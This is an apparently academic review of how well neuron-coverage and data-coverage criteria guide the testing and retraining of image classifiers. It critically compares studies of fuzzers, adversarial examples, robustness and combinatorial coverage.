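| How the tool changes images | LeNet-4: errors per image | LeNet-4: wrong labels in total | VGG-19: errors per image | VGG-19: wrong labels in total |
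|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT's learned choice of neurons | 951 | 73 | 5,301 | 265 |
| Neurons at random | 192 | 38 | 1,135 | 56 |
| Inactive neurons (DeepXplore's rule) | 30 | 26 | 695 | 25 |
| Most active neurons (DLFuzz) | 542 | 3 | 4,713 | 9 |
| Three DLFuzz rules in turn | 424 | 33 | 2,131 | 100 |
| Random noise (TensorFuzz) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ADAPT's errors can't come from an explicit attack, so the critique doesn't fully explain them. But following gradients seems to matter more than coverage does. TensorFuzz also uses coverage to choose which inputs to keep, and it tried more than twice as many mutants as ADAPT on LeNet-4, but it found no errors on any of the four networks.

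Lee and colleagues ran DeepXplore's rule, which targets inactive neurons, on one network at a time and without the disagreement goal, so its row in the table roughly shows what half of that tool contributes. On both networks, the rule found fewer errors than picking neurons at random. On LeNet-4 it reached the second-highest NC of the six but ranked fourth for variety of wrong labels. This is an exception to Lee and colleagues' conclusion that coverage and the variety of labels are highly correlated, although the two rankings matched exactly on VGG-19.

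Every tool in this comparison used coverage. Even the one that picked neurons at random kept only images that increased coverage. A useful baseline would be an ordinary attack, such as C&W or JSMA, aimed at each wrong class in turn. The 20 digits have 180 possible wrong labels, nine for each, and ADAPT found 73 of them on LeNet-4 and 109 on LeNet-5. The experiment did not measure how many an ordinary attack would find in ten minutes per digit.

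Sun and colleagues also make no such comparison for sign-sign coverage, and one of their two search methods starts with an attack. For large networks, they use FGSM to make the second image of each pair, then move it towards or away from the original until the pair satisfies the coverage condition. On VGG-16, with 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups, 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on the size of the groups. We can't tell what the coverage condition added without knowing how many of the FGSM images already fooled the network before the search moved them.

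A recent study has the same gap. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to raise KMNC, NBC and SNAC together. The algorithm evolves combinations of blur, brightness and contrast changes to different areas of an image. The study compares it with DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and DeepSmartFuzzer, which are all guided by coverage.

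Li, Wong and colleagues see a correlation between high coverage and the number of adversarial examples, but much higher coverage produced only slightly more of them. On their CIFAR-10 network, the evolutionary search reached 62.7% KMNC, compared with 50.1% for TensorFuzz. It produced 662 adversarial examples from 1,024 images, while TensorFuzz guided by KMNC produced 601. The network is only 78% accurate, so it would misclassify about 230 of 1,024 ordinary photographs without any search. On LeNet-1, DeepHunter had slightly lower KMNC than the evolutionary search but found more adversarial examples, 101 against 87. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz were the fastest, while the slowest evolutionary search took nearly 800 minutes on VGG-19.

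That leaves three experiments that include a search that ignores coverage, and their results conflict. Adding a coverage goal reduced the number of failing inputs found by Pei and colleagues and by Harel-Canada and colleagues, but multiplied the number found by Xie and colleagues. A plausible reason is that the first two searches already follow a gradient towards a wrong answer, and a second goal pulls them away from it. DeepHunter, the tool Xie and colleagues built, follows no gradient, so using coverage to choose which mutants to save may help it move further from its starting inputs. If so, the critique is right about tools that contain an attack. Coverage may help fuzzers that have no gradient to follow, but none of these studies compared it with a rule for saving mutants that takes less computation.

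### Are the generated inputs still valid tests?

All these tools treat the original image's label as correct for the changed image. If a tool distorts a 4 until it becomes a 9, a network that classifies it as a 9 is right, but the tool reports an error. If the changed image no longer shows a digit, no digit label is correct.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest on driving scenes, and many of the generated images were completely white but kept their original steering angles. DeepXplore's lighting rule allows this because it keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, and enough equal increases bring every pixel to 255.

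Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied the problem across several generators. Automated validators judged 84% of the generated inputs valid, meaning recognisable as part of the task, though some of these no longer had the expected label. The validators agreed with human judges 78% of the time and were less reliable on feature-rich data. If that agreement rate held for all the generated inputs, people might judge anywhere from 62% to 94% of them valid.

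An error count can be misleading even if only 16% of the inputs are invalid, because a network is more likely to change its prediction on a ruined image. Suppose a fuzzer generates 1,000 inputs, of which 160 are invalid, and the network's prediction changes on half of the invalid inputs and 5% of the valid ones. The fuzzer then reports 122 errors, but 80 of them are meaningless because they come from invalid inputs.

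Coverage goals can make this worse by rewarding unusual activity. When Sun and colleagues also required their search on VGG-16 to push neuron activations beyond the range seen in training, the share of adversarial examples rose to 22.7%, but these were much further from the original images than those found with sign-sign coverage alone. Li, Wong and colleagues suspect that DeepHunter did well on LeNet-1 partly because shifting and rotating digits sometimes changes their meaning. DeepHunter's developers knew of this risk and allow only one such change per image.

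The usual safeguard is a limit on distance. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain that when their tool DeepConcolic finds an input that raises coverage, it then rejects the input if any pixel has changed by more than a set amount, or alternatively if too many pixels have changed. Users can add filters for requirements that a distance limit can't express, such as rules that link the values in a set of sensor readings.

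A strict limit on how much a tool can change an input keeps the original label correct, but it also restricts the errors that the tool can find. If every accepted test is a slightly changed copy of a correctly classified input, every error is an adversarial example by definition. Such a tool cannot show whether coverage would help testers find the network's mistakes on new, ordinary inputs.

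## Experiments that compare or retrain models

Developers usually repair a neural network by retraining it, which means adding the failed tests, with the correct labels, to the training data and continuing the training. Inventors of coverage criteria have offered the results of such retraining as evidence for their criteria. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) quotes two such claims. (This team is not the one led by Yan and Chen that compared test suites.) Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on DeepXplore's tests improved accuracy by up to 3%, and Kim and colleagues reported an improvement of up to 77.5% against adversarial examples. Neither figure shows whether higher coverage makes a network more robust.

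### Coverage and robustness across 100 models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with FGSM, JSMA and C&W, and retrained it three times, each time on the original data plus the successful adversarial examples from one attack, for a total of 100 networks. They computed 25 measures: eight of coverage, two of robustness, and 15 of the attacks and the retraining. The study took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

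Their first robustness measure is a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which for simple networks is the product of the layers' constants. This is a poor measure of robustness because doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles the class scores and the bound, but doesn't change the network's answers or its adversarial examples. The second measure, the CLEVER score, avoids this problem. It estimates how much a given image must change before the network's answer can change, so a higher score means a more robust network.

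Dong and colleagues compared the measures with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (share of model pairs that two measures rank the same way) − (share that they rank oppositely)

Neuron coverage (NC) correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score, at −0.16 to −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER, and only strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) had a positive correlation, which was weak.

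These correlations are weak evidence about testing, because every network for a given data set had the same test suite, the standard test images, so coverage differed only because the networks did. If the same tests cover 95% of a short program and 60% of a long one, they test the short program more thoroughly, but we can't infer which program has more bugs. The correlations do show that developers can't use the coverage of a standard test set to pick the most robust of several networks.

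A second analysis tests more directly the claim that testing improves a network. For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues compared the rise in coverage from adding the adversarial examples to the test set with the gain in robustness from retraining. They found no significant correlation, except a negative one between top-k coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10. The number of added examples varied, because the attacks succeeded on as few as 25% of images for one family of networks and on 94% for another. This variation would tend to create a positive correlation, since more examples should raise coverage and might also improve robustness, but none appeared. However, with 33 retrained networks on CIFAR-10, a correlation has to exceed about 0.24 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. The GoogLeNet networks also often showed correlations opposite to those of the other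 networks, and pooling them all could hide a relation that holds within one architecture.

Dong and colleagues also found that NC, KMNC, top-k coverage and both surprise measures tend to rise together, as do NBC and SNAC. The link between NBC and SNAC is almost automatic, because NBC is exactly half of SNAC whenever tests can't reach the lower regions.

Yan, Tao and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.94 between NBC and SNAC. They write that these two have little or no correlation with the other criteria, but they report correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 with KMNC. NC at a threshold of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with NC at a threshold of 0.9. A tester who reports KMNC, NBC and SNAC together is therefore partly measuring the same thing three times, and one who reports only NC may get a different ranking by changing the threshold.

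### What a gain from retraining can show

Retraining on coverage-guided tests changes several things at once. To find out which of them helped, an experimenter would have to retrain the same network on equal numbers of:

1. new, unaltered images
2. altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones
3. altered images that the network gets wrong
4. altered images that the network gets wrong and that also raise coverage

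Coverage contributes the difference in accuracy between a network retrained on inputs it got wrong and the same network retrained on an equal number of such inputs that also raised coverage. Suppose a network classifies 40% of blurred images correctly. Its accuracy rises to 85% after retraining on 1,000 blurred images that it got wrong, or to 86% if it is retrained instead on 1,000 such images that also raised coverage. The 46-point gain is useful, but coverage accounts for only one point of it.

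The measured gain also depends on the test images. A network trained on blurred images will probably do better on other blurred images, whether or not it resists attacks any better.

### Coverage-guided tests against a gradient attack

Yan, Tao and colleagues compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with the gradient attack PGD on eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers (SVHN). Each method generated 1,000 images per network. The networks misclassified 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images and 89% to 100% of PGD's. PGD's rate was higher on every network except VGG-16, where DeepHunter reached 94.4% and PGD 88.7%.

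PGD also changed individual pixels less. On MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.3 for PGD and more than 0.96 for DeepHunter, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure puts DeepHunter at a disadvantage, because moving a white digit one pixel to the side already turns some black pixels white. Yan, Tao and colleagues agree that the measure isn't ideal for such changes. Guo and colleagues point out that coverage-guided testing aims to explore rarely tested parts of a network, not just to cause errors, so a lower error rate isn't enough to judge whether its tests are useful.

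Yan, Tao and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on the 2019 critique. In the first, they adapted a gradient attack so that it also limited the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time on every network. An attacker can therefore find adversarial examples that barely change coverage, as expected from the two-neuron example. In the second, they counted top-k patterns, the combinations of most active neurons across all layers. The count rose almost linearly as they added images, at nearly the same rate for natural and adversarial images. They conclude that this criterion is almost equivalent to counting the inputs, as the arithmetic of joint cells implies.

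To test how coverage affects training, researchers added coverage-increasing images to the training data, 250 at a time, and retrained the network after each of ten additions. None of their 11 quality measures improved steadily, and the correlations between coverage and quality were all between −0.4 and 0.4. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because retraining the same network twice gives slightly different results and, on MNIST, all 2,500 images enlarged the training set by only about 4%.

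Their main retraining experiment compared networks retrained on coverage-guided images with networks that had adversarial training, which repeatedly generates new PGD examples against the current network and trains on them. The table gives accuracy after retraining for three of the eight networks, with the change from the original network in brackets.

| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | Under PGD attack |
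|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% (−0.3) | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | PGD examples | 97.0% (−2.0) | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% |
| First SVHN network | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% |
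| First SVHN network | PGD examples | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% |

Retraining on coverage-guided images left seven of the eight networks with at most 1.1% accuracy under PGD attacks. The eighth, VGG-16, failed to train properly, and its accuracy fell to 10% even on ordinary images, no better than guessing. After adversarial training, accuracy under PGD attacks was between 9.6% and 50.6%, but accuracy on coverage-guided images fell for five of the eight.

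Each kind of retraining thus helped mainly against the kind of change the network had trained on. This is a strong reason not to rely on DeepHunter's coverage-guided images for protection against gradient attacks. It is weaker evidence about coverage itself, because the two methods alter images in different ways and adversarial training keeps producing new examples as the network changes. The gains on coverage-guided images are also hard to interpret, because these images can't be like the ones in the first comparison. LeNet-1 misclassified 92.5% of DeepHunter's images there, but in this comparison it classified about 88% of the coverage-guided images correctly before retraining.

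### Retraining with and without the coverage condition

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and a set of satellite images, and added the missing control. They altered training images at random, kept the misclassified ones that activated new neurons, retrained the network, and repeated the process on the new version. In the control runs, they instead kept misclassified images that activated no new neurons.

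They compared the resulting networks on the same 11 quality measures with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. No difference was significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This experiment compares the third and fourth kinds of image in the list above, so it tests coverage much more directly than the comparison with PGD does. It doesn't prove that coverage has no effect. The p-values are consistent with two groups of about eleven networks each, and a test of that size usually detects only differences larger than one standard deviation. Their algorithm also uses neuron coverage as its coverage condition, so the result may not hold for surprise coverage.

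Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient attacks cause more errors (p < 0.001) and that adversarial training lowers accuracy on coverage-guided tests (p = 0.024). Yan, Tao and colleagues had attributed the second result to changes such as rotation, which PGD can't make. Yang and colleagues therefore limited DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise, but adversarial training was no better at repairing those errors. They conclude that the two methods find different defects even when they alter images in the same way. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because brightening a whole image can change every pixel by more than PGD's limit allows.

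Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a more practical task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on 10,000 photographs and set aside 5,000 others for finding errors. They altered these 5,000 either with natural changes, such as adjusting brightness, flipping and cropping, or with Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report many false objects. An altered photograph counted as a bug if the detector's precision on it fell to 60% or less of its precision on the original (30% in a stricter version). For eight of the ten models retrained on each kind of change, the altered photograph also had to have higher coverage than the original.

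The search found several thousand bugs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that retraining on them improved mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for how accurately a detector locates objects. The average relative gains ranged from 26.21% to 64.24% across different kinds of robustness. Coverage made no clear difference.

| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | Gain with coverage condition | Gain without it |
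|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Unaltered | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Daedalus attack | Unaltered | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Daedalus attack | Corrupted | 35.93% | 36.38% |
| Daedalus attack | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |

The gain was larger without the coverage condition in five of the six rows, but this doesn't show that coverage does harm. Only two models in each group had no coverage condition, and for natural changes their gains on adversarial images were 58.34% and 68.58%. That gap is three times as large as the difference between the two columns. Also, the coverage condition can only remove bugs, so the models trained with it may have had fewer new training images.

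The gain of about 26% on unaltered photographs suggests that some of the improvement may come from training on more photographs of people. When the natural changes exposed a bug, Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both the altered photograph and its original to the set of bugs, and the original came from the 5,000 photographs that the first detector had never trained on. Retraining on the same number of new photographs, chosen without looking for bugs, would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra photographs.

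Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report much larger gains in *FuzzInsight* but leave the role of coverage open. They fuzzed networks on four image data sets with changes such as fog, rain and motion blur. Retraining on the resulting errors raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by 77.53 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points. Before retraining, the network had got all the images used for retraining wrong. If it had also got all the other fuzzed images wrong, its accuracy on them started at zero, which would help explain why the gain is so much larger than those in the table for DeepHunter.

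The gains differed only modestly between the seven criteria. The study's 84 set-ups combined these criteria with three ways of choosing starting images and four data sets, so none of them fuzzed without a coverage criterion. One would expect similar results from very different criteria if most of the gain came from the altered images. Fuzzing time differed far more, averaging about two hours with the fastest criterion, which measures how test inputs spread around the centres of the classes, and more than two days with KMNC. Vekariya and colleagues reasonably recommend the faster criteria.

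### Choosing tests by their loss

If the aim is a more robust network, testers can choose tests for their value in training instead of their coverage. *RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, starts from the loss, which training reduces and FGSM and PGD increase. A test with a high loss is a strong adversarial example, and adversarial training teaches the network to handle such examples. But some images reach a high loss more easily than others, so comparing raw losses would favour tests made from those images.

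Their main measure, first-order loss (FOL), instead estimates how close a test is to the highest loss in its neighbourhood. For changes of up to ε, measured as ordinary distance, it is

FOL(x) = ε · ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖

The gradient of the loss is zero at a peak, so a low FOL indicates a test whose loss an attacker can hardly increase. The gradient is also close to zero where the network is confidently right, so a low FOL is informative only for tests that the network fails. RobOT has two ways to select tests for retraining. One takes half the tests from the highest FOL values and half from the lowest. The other divides the range of FOL into equal sections and draws the same number of tests from each.

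The second rule closely resembles a coverage criterion, since it divides a quantity into cells and selects inputs to fill them all. But that quantity is a single number related to the network's errors, so the rule avoids both the huge number of joint cells and the weak link between one neuron's output and a wrong answer. Dividing a quantity into cells therefore doesn't by itself make a selection rule uninformative.

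Wang and colleagues compared a fuzzer guided by FOL with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool that learns which neurons to activate. They gave each tool the same time to generate tests for four networks, then retrained the networks and measured their accuracy on 20,000 adversarial examples, half from FGSM and half from PGD. These are the results after 20 minutes.

| Data set | Tests from FOL fuzzer | Tests from ADAPT | Robustness gain, FOL fuzzer | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
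|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

The FOL fuzzer produced fewer tests but a larger gain on every data set. Ranking the two tools by the number of errors they found would therefore have favoured the one that improved the network less. Retraining on ADAPT's tests still helped a good deal against gradient attacks, while DeepHunter's images had given almost no protection in Yan, Tao and colleagues' experiment. Unlike DeepHunter, ADAPT follows gradients, which again suggests that how a tool alters images matters more than its coverage criterion.

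The comparison favours the FOL fuzzer in one respect, because its search includes a term that lowers the network's confidence in its current answer. This makes its tests more like the FGSM and PGD examples in the evaluation than ADAPT's are. Wang and colleagues also tested networks retrained on FGSM and PGD examples on inputs from coverage-guided tools. Accuracy was 18.6 to 26.4 points lower on these inputs than on the attacks, depending on the tool. Choosing tests by loss improves robustness to similar attacks, but varied tests are still needed.

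### Measuring how one input's neuron outputs change

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, keep the idea of watching neurons but give up the test suite. They note that images of the same class activate similar neurons, so they see no sense in trying to activate as many as possible. Their "neuron coverage change rate" compares the neuron outputs for an input with those for the same input after adding a little random noise:

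NCCR(x) = ‖F(x + noise) − F(x)‖

Here F(x) is the list of neuron outputs. The measure shows how sensitive a network is around one input, and a low value is supposed to indicate robustness. Despite the name, it doesn't count covered neurons and has no threshold.

Pu and colleagues tested NCCR on three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each data set, one network had ordinary training and classified 0% of images correctly under a PGD attack. The other two were trained on adversarial examples and classified about 94% correctly under attack on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had clearly higher NCCR values on both data sets. But the two robust networks were almost equally accurate under attack, so the experiment mainly shows that NCCR can distinguish a network with no robustness from one with a lot.

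The measure also depends on the scale of the neuron outputs. In a ReLU network, a developer can double the weights and biases that feed one layer and halve the weights that lead out of it. The network then gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples, but that layer's outputs change twice as much under noise. NCCR can therefore rank two equally robust networks differently, and six networks are too few to show how often this matters.

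Pu and colleagues also use NCCR to detect adversarial examples within a single network, where the scale is fixed. Such examples often lie close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the total change overlapped for natural and adversarial images, so they trained a small classifier on the detailed changes instead. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random natural image. On LeNet-5, a classifier trained on FGSM examples scored above 0.99 for FGSM, PGD and C&W but 0.92 for JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and so differs most from random noise. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated earlier detectors by designing attacks to evade them, but they didn't test their own detector against such attacks.

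## Coverage measured against real data

Structural criteria usually divide the number of cells a test suite reaches by the total number of cells, including any that no natural input could fill. In response to the 2019 critique, some researchers compare one collection of natural data with another, while others count only the cells that realistic inputs are likely to fill. Li and colleagues, who wrote the critique, use cells to choose which natural inputs to label.

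### Comparing two data sets

Set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC), which Lanus and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the share of value combinations in one data set that are absent from another:

SDCC(A, B) = (combinations in A but not in B) / (combinations in A)

A high value means a large gap, despite the word "coverage". The value is 0 if B contains every combination in A, and 1 if A and B have no combinations in common.

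Take five photographs of roads, described by three factors.

| | Weather | Time | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photo 1 | Sun | Day | City |
| Training photo 2 | Sun | Night | City |
| Training photo 3 | Rain | Day | Highway |
| Test photo 1 | Sun | Day | City |
| Test photo 2 | Rain | Night | City |

The training photos contain eight different pairs of values and the test photos contain six. Two of the test pairs, rain at night and rain in the city, never occur in training, so SDCC(test, training) is 2/6, or 33%. Four of the training pairs never occur in the tests, so SDCC(training, test) is 4/8, or 50%. The training photos include both rain and night, so checking single values would have missed the gap.

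SDCC excludes combinations that appear in neither data set, so cells that natural inputs cannot fill do not affect the result. But it records only whether a combination is present, not how often it appears. One photo of a rainy night among a million would count as covering that combination, although a network would learn little from it.

### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested SDCC on MNIST digits. They took 1,000 images of each digit and rotated them in steps of 15 degrees, which gave 10,000 images at each angle. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on the other 1,000 and on all the rotated ones.

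They described each image by four factors:

- the digit
- whether that digit has a closed loop
- which quarter of the images it belongs to by average brightness
- which of 25 regions it falls in

The regions come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. Cody and colleagues trained one on upright digits, reduced its lists to two numbers per image, and divided the resulting plane into 25 squares.

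With four factors, each image has six pairs of values. An image counts as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never occurs among the upright images. In the table, "lost pairs", or SDCC(0, θ), appear in the upright images but not in the rotated ones. "New pairs", or SDCC(θ, 0), appear in the rotated images but not in the upright ones.

| Angle θ | Accuracy | Lost pairs | New pairs | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
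|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 2,547 | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

(At 75°, the printed numbers of covered and uncovered images add up to 10,090, so one of them is wrong.)

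The network was less accurate on uncovered images at every angle, often by a wide margin. SDCC can therefore help a tester find difficult images, but it is much less useful for deciding which images are safe. At 90°, the network misread 79% of the covered images. At 15°, only 161 images were uncovered, and more than 90% of the network's errors were on covered images.

Combinations also did better than regions alone. Cody and colleagues tried a looser rule under which one uncovered image makes its whole region uncovered. With this rule, the difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered images shrank to 4 points at 15°, and at 75° and 90° the network was slightly more accurate on the uncovered images.

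### Does SDCC answer the critique?

Cody and colleagues accept that the critique may hold for DeepGauge and DeepCT, but reply that artificial combinations don't affect SDCC because it compares natural inputs with natural inputs. They also say their results "clearly falsify" the critique's finding that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs.

The first reply is right about sparsity, but the second goes too far, because only the lost pairs track accuracy. The share of new pairs peaks at 45° and then falls while accuracy keeps dropping. Over the six rotated sets, its rank correlation with accuracy is only −0.39, which is far from significant. This is surprising, because the network never trained on the new pairs, so one would expect them to matter more.

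Lost pairs measure what the tests leave out, so they are an odd explanation for errors. A test set of one upright 7 has six pairs and lacks nearly all the others in the training data, but the network would almost certainly classify the digit correctly. The number of lost pairs correlates with accuracy in this experiment partly because every rotated set contains the same 10,000 digits.

Seven angles are also very few, and all were tested on the same network. Any measure that grows steadily with rotation, including the angle itself, has a perfect rank correlation with accuracy here. Cody and colleagues added the region factor because they needed a factor that depends on rotation. In initial experiments without it, they found no correlation between coverage and error. The result therefore depends on knowing how the test data will differ from the training data, which testers often don't know.

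Another problem is that this version of SDCC depends on the label, which is one of the four factors and also determines whether an image has a loop. Testers can't compute coverage until they have labelled the test images, and by then they can measure accuracy directly. The label also makes the result less surprising. A rotated 7 may be uncovered because it falls in a region where the autoencoder never placed an upright 7. If upright 1s are common there, the classifier may well read the 7 as a 1. Using the label in this way makes SDCC close to distance-based surprise, which compares an input with the training data of its own class.

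Cody and colleagues argue that their results apply to structural coverage because looking at the data is equivalent to looking at a network's input layer. But the input layer receives pixels, not the label or the regions of a separate autoencoder, so the experiment doesn't test the neuron-based criteria that Li and colleagues criticised.

The experiment also includes no adversarial examples. An attack such as C&W makes very small changes, so it would not alter the digit or its loop and would rarely move the image to another brightness group or region. Most of its adversarial examples would therefore count as covered. SDCC avoids the sparsity of natural inputs, but a covered cell can still contain adversarial examples.

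### Using SDCC to choose training data

Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets. One network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15°, and the other on 4,000 digits at each of 0°, 15° and 30°. They tested both on 30,000 digits at 30°, 45° and 60°. With the mixed training set, uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%.

Differences in the training data could also explain the result. The second network had a third more training images, and some were at 30°, one of the test angles. There were only 10,000 images at each angle, so the 10,000 test images at 30° apparently included the 4,000 it had trained on.

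In a third experiment, Cody and colleagues retrained the upright network on digits at 60°, 75° or 90°. Retraining on uncovered images alone brought no improvement. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample made the network worse than retraining on the random sample alone, although images chosen by the looser, region-based rule helped. They suggest that uncovered images are edge cases that distort the decision boundary. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) nevertheless uses SDCC to choose which data to label, and cites a finding by Lanus and colleagues that data sets with greater coverage produce better models.

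### Six more data sets

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) acknowledge that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the data set. They tried to reduce this dependence with metric learning, which transforms the data so that different classes lie further apart. They used six small data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and did not include the label among the factors.

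For each data set, they trained three kinds of classifier and divided the test data into correctly and incorrectly classified items. They then measured how many of the training combinations each group lacked. A large difference between the groups was meant to show that SDCC can anticipate errors. Metric learning increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant change in 5, and reduced it in 3, all on the rice data.

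These differences may come from the group sizes. The wine data set has 178 wines, about 36 of them in the test set. A classifier with 85% accuracy gets about 31 right and 5 wrong. Thirteen features, each divided into five ranges, have 1,950 possible pairs of values. Each wine contains 78 of these pairs, so 5 wines can cover at most 390, while 31 wines can cover far more. The smaller group will therefore lack more of the training combinations even if the errors are random.

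Two of Cody and Freeman's findings fit this explanation. The difference grows with accuracy, as expected if it comes from group size, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors. And the difference was close to zero only for a classifier of yeast proteins with 48% accuracy, whose errors and correctly classified items are almost equal in number. Comparing the errors with an equal number of correctly classified items would show whether group size explains the difference. Cody and Freeman also learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test items, which testers wouldn't have in advance.

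### Coverage of a learned space

Choosing factors by hand is difficult for photographs, so in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), Byun and Rayadurgam proposed learning them with a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is an autoencoder whose training pushes the numbers in its compressed lists towards a standard bell curve. The space of these lists is called the latent space, and one of its dimensions might correspond to the thickness of a digit's strokes. Testers divide each dimension into k sections that contain equal shares of the data. With d dimensions there are kᵈ joint cells, and full coverage requires a test in every one.

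The latent space has far fewer dimensions than the image. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) divides each of seven latent dimensions into five or six sections, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Its coverage measure, manifold combination coverage (MCC), is the share of these cells that the tests reach. Even so, 10,000 tests can reach at most 13% of the cells with five sections per dimension, and 4% with six.

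They evaluated MCC on three networks for each of three tasks: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car. For each task they assembled a large pool of images, which included corrupted ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not for steering. They went through the pool in random order and kept each image that reached a new cell, up to 10,000 images. They also tried ordering the pool by the network's uncertainty about each image. The table shows the share of selected tests that the networks failed when each dimension was divided into six sections.

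| Task | Random choice | MCC | Most uncertain images | MCC, most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% | 25–29% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 11% | 11–12% | 25–43% | 23–40% |
| Steering | 16–17% | 40–65% | 56–78% | 41–69% |

MCC found fewer failures than random choice on MNIST, about the same number on CIFAR-10 and far more on the steering task. Its steering suites also matched the training data's mix of steering angles more closely. A likely explanation is that road recordings contain many nearly identical images, and MCC skips most of them. But choosing the images the network was most uncertain about found more failures than MCC on all nine networks, and adding MCC to that rule lowered the number every time.

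Byun and colleagues don't present MCC as a test for adversarial examples. They compare the difference between ordinary and adversarial errors to the difference between functional and penetration testing of software, and say that testers must check for each separately. MCC doesn't depend on the network under test, so a given suite gets the same score whether or not the network is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

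### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

A network accepts any image of the right size, including meaningless ones, and these can activate neurons too. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that such invalid inputs raise neuron-based coverage, so a suite with higher coverage isn't necessarily better. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, tried to solve this problem and the problem of too many cells together. Their method has five steps:

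1. A detector removes test inputs that look unlike the training data.
2. A VAE turns each remaining input into a list of latent numbers.
3. The method drops dimensions that carry almost no information, and inputs whose lists would be very improbable.
4. It divides each remaining dimension into sections of equal probability.
5. It counts the combinations of t sections that the tests reach, and divides by the number of combinations that are probable enough to occur.

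Dola and colleagues give a small example with four test images and a VAE trained on simple white shapes. The detector removes one image because it is entirely black. Dividing each of the VAE's five latent dimensions into four sections gives 20 cells, and the other three images reach 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. The VAE can also generate images from chosen latent values, so they chose values in the nine empty cells and generated two new images that raised coverage to 100%.

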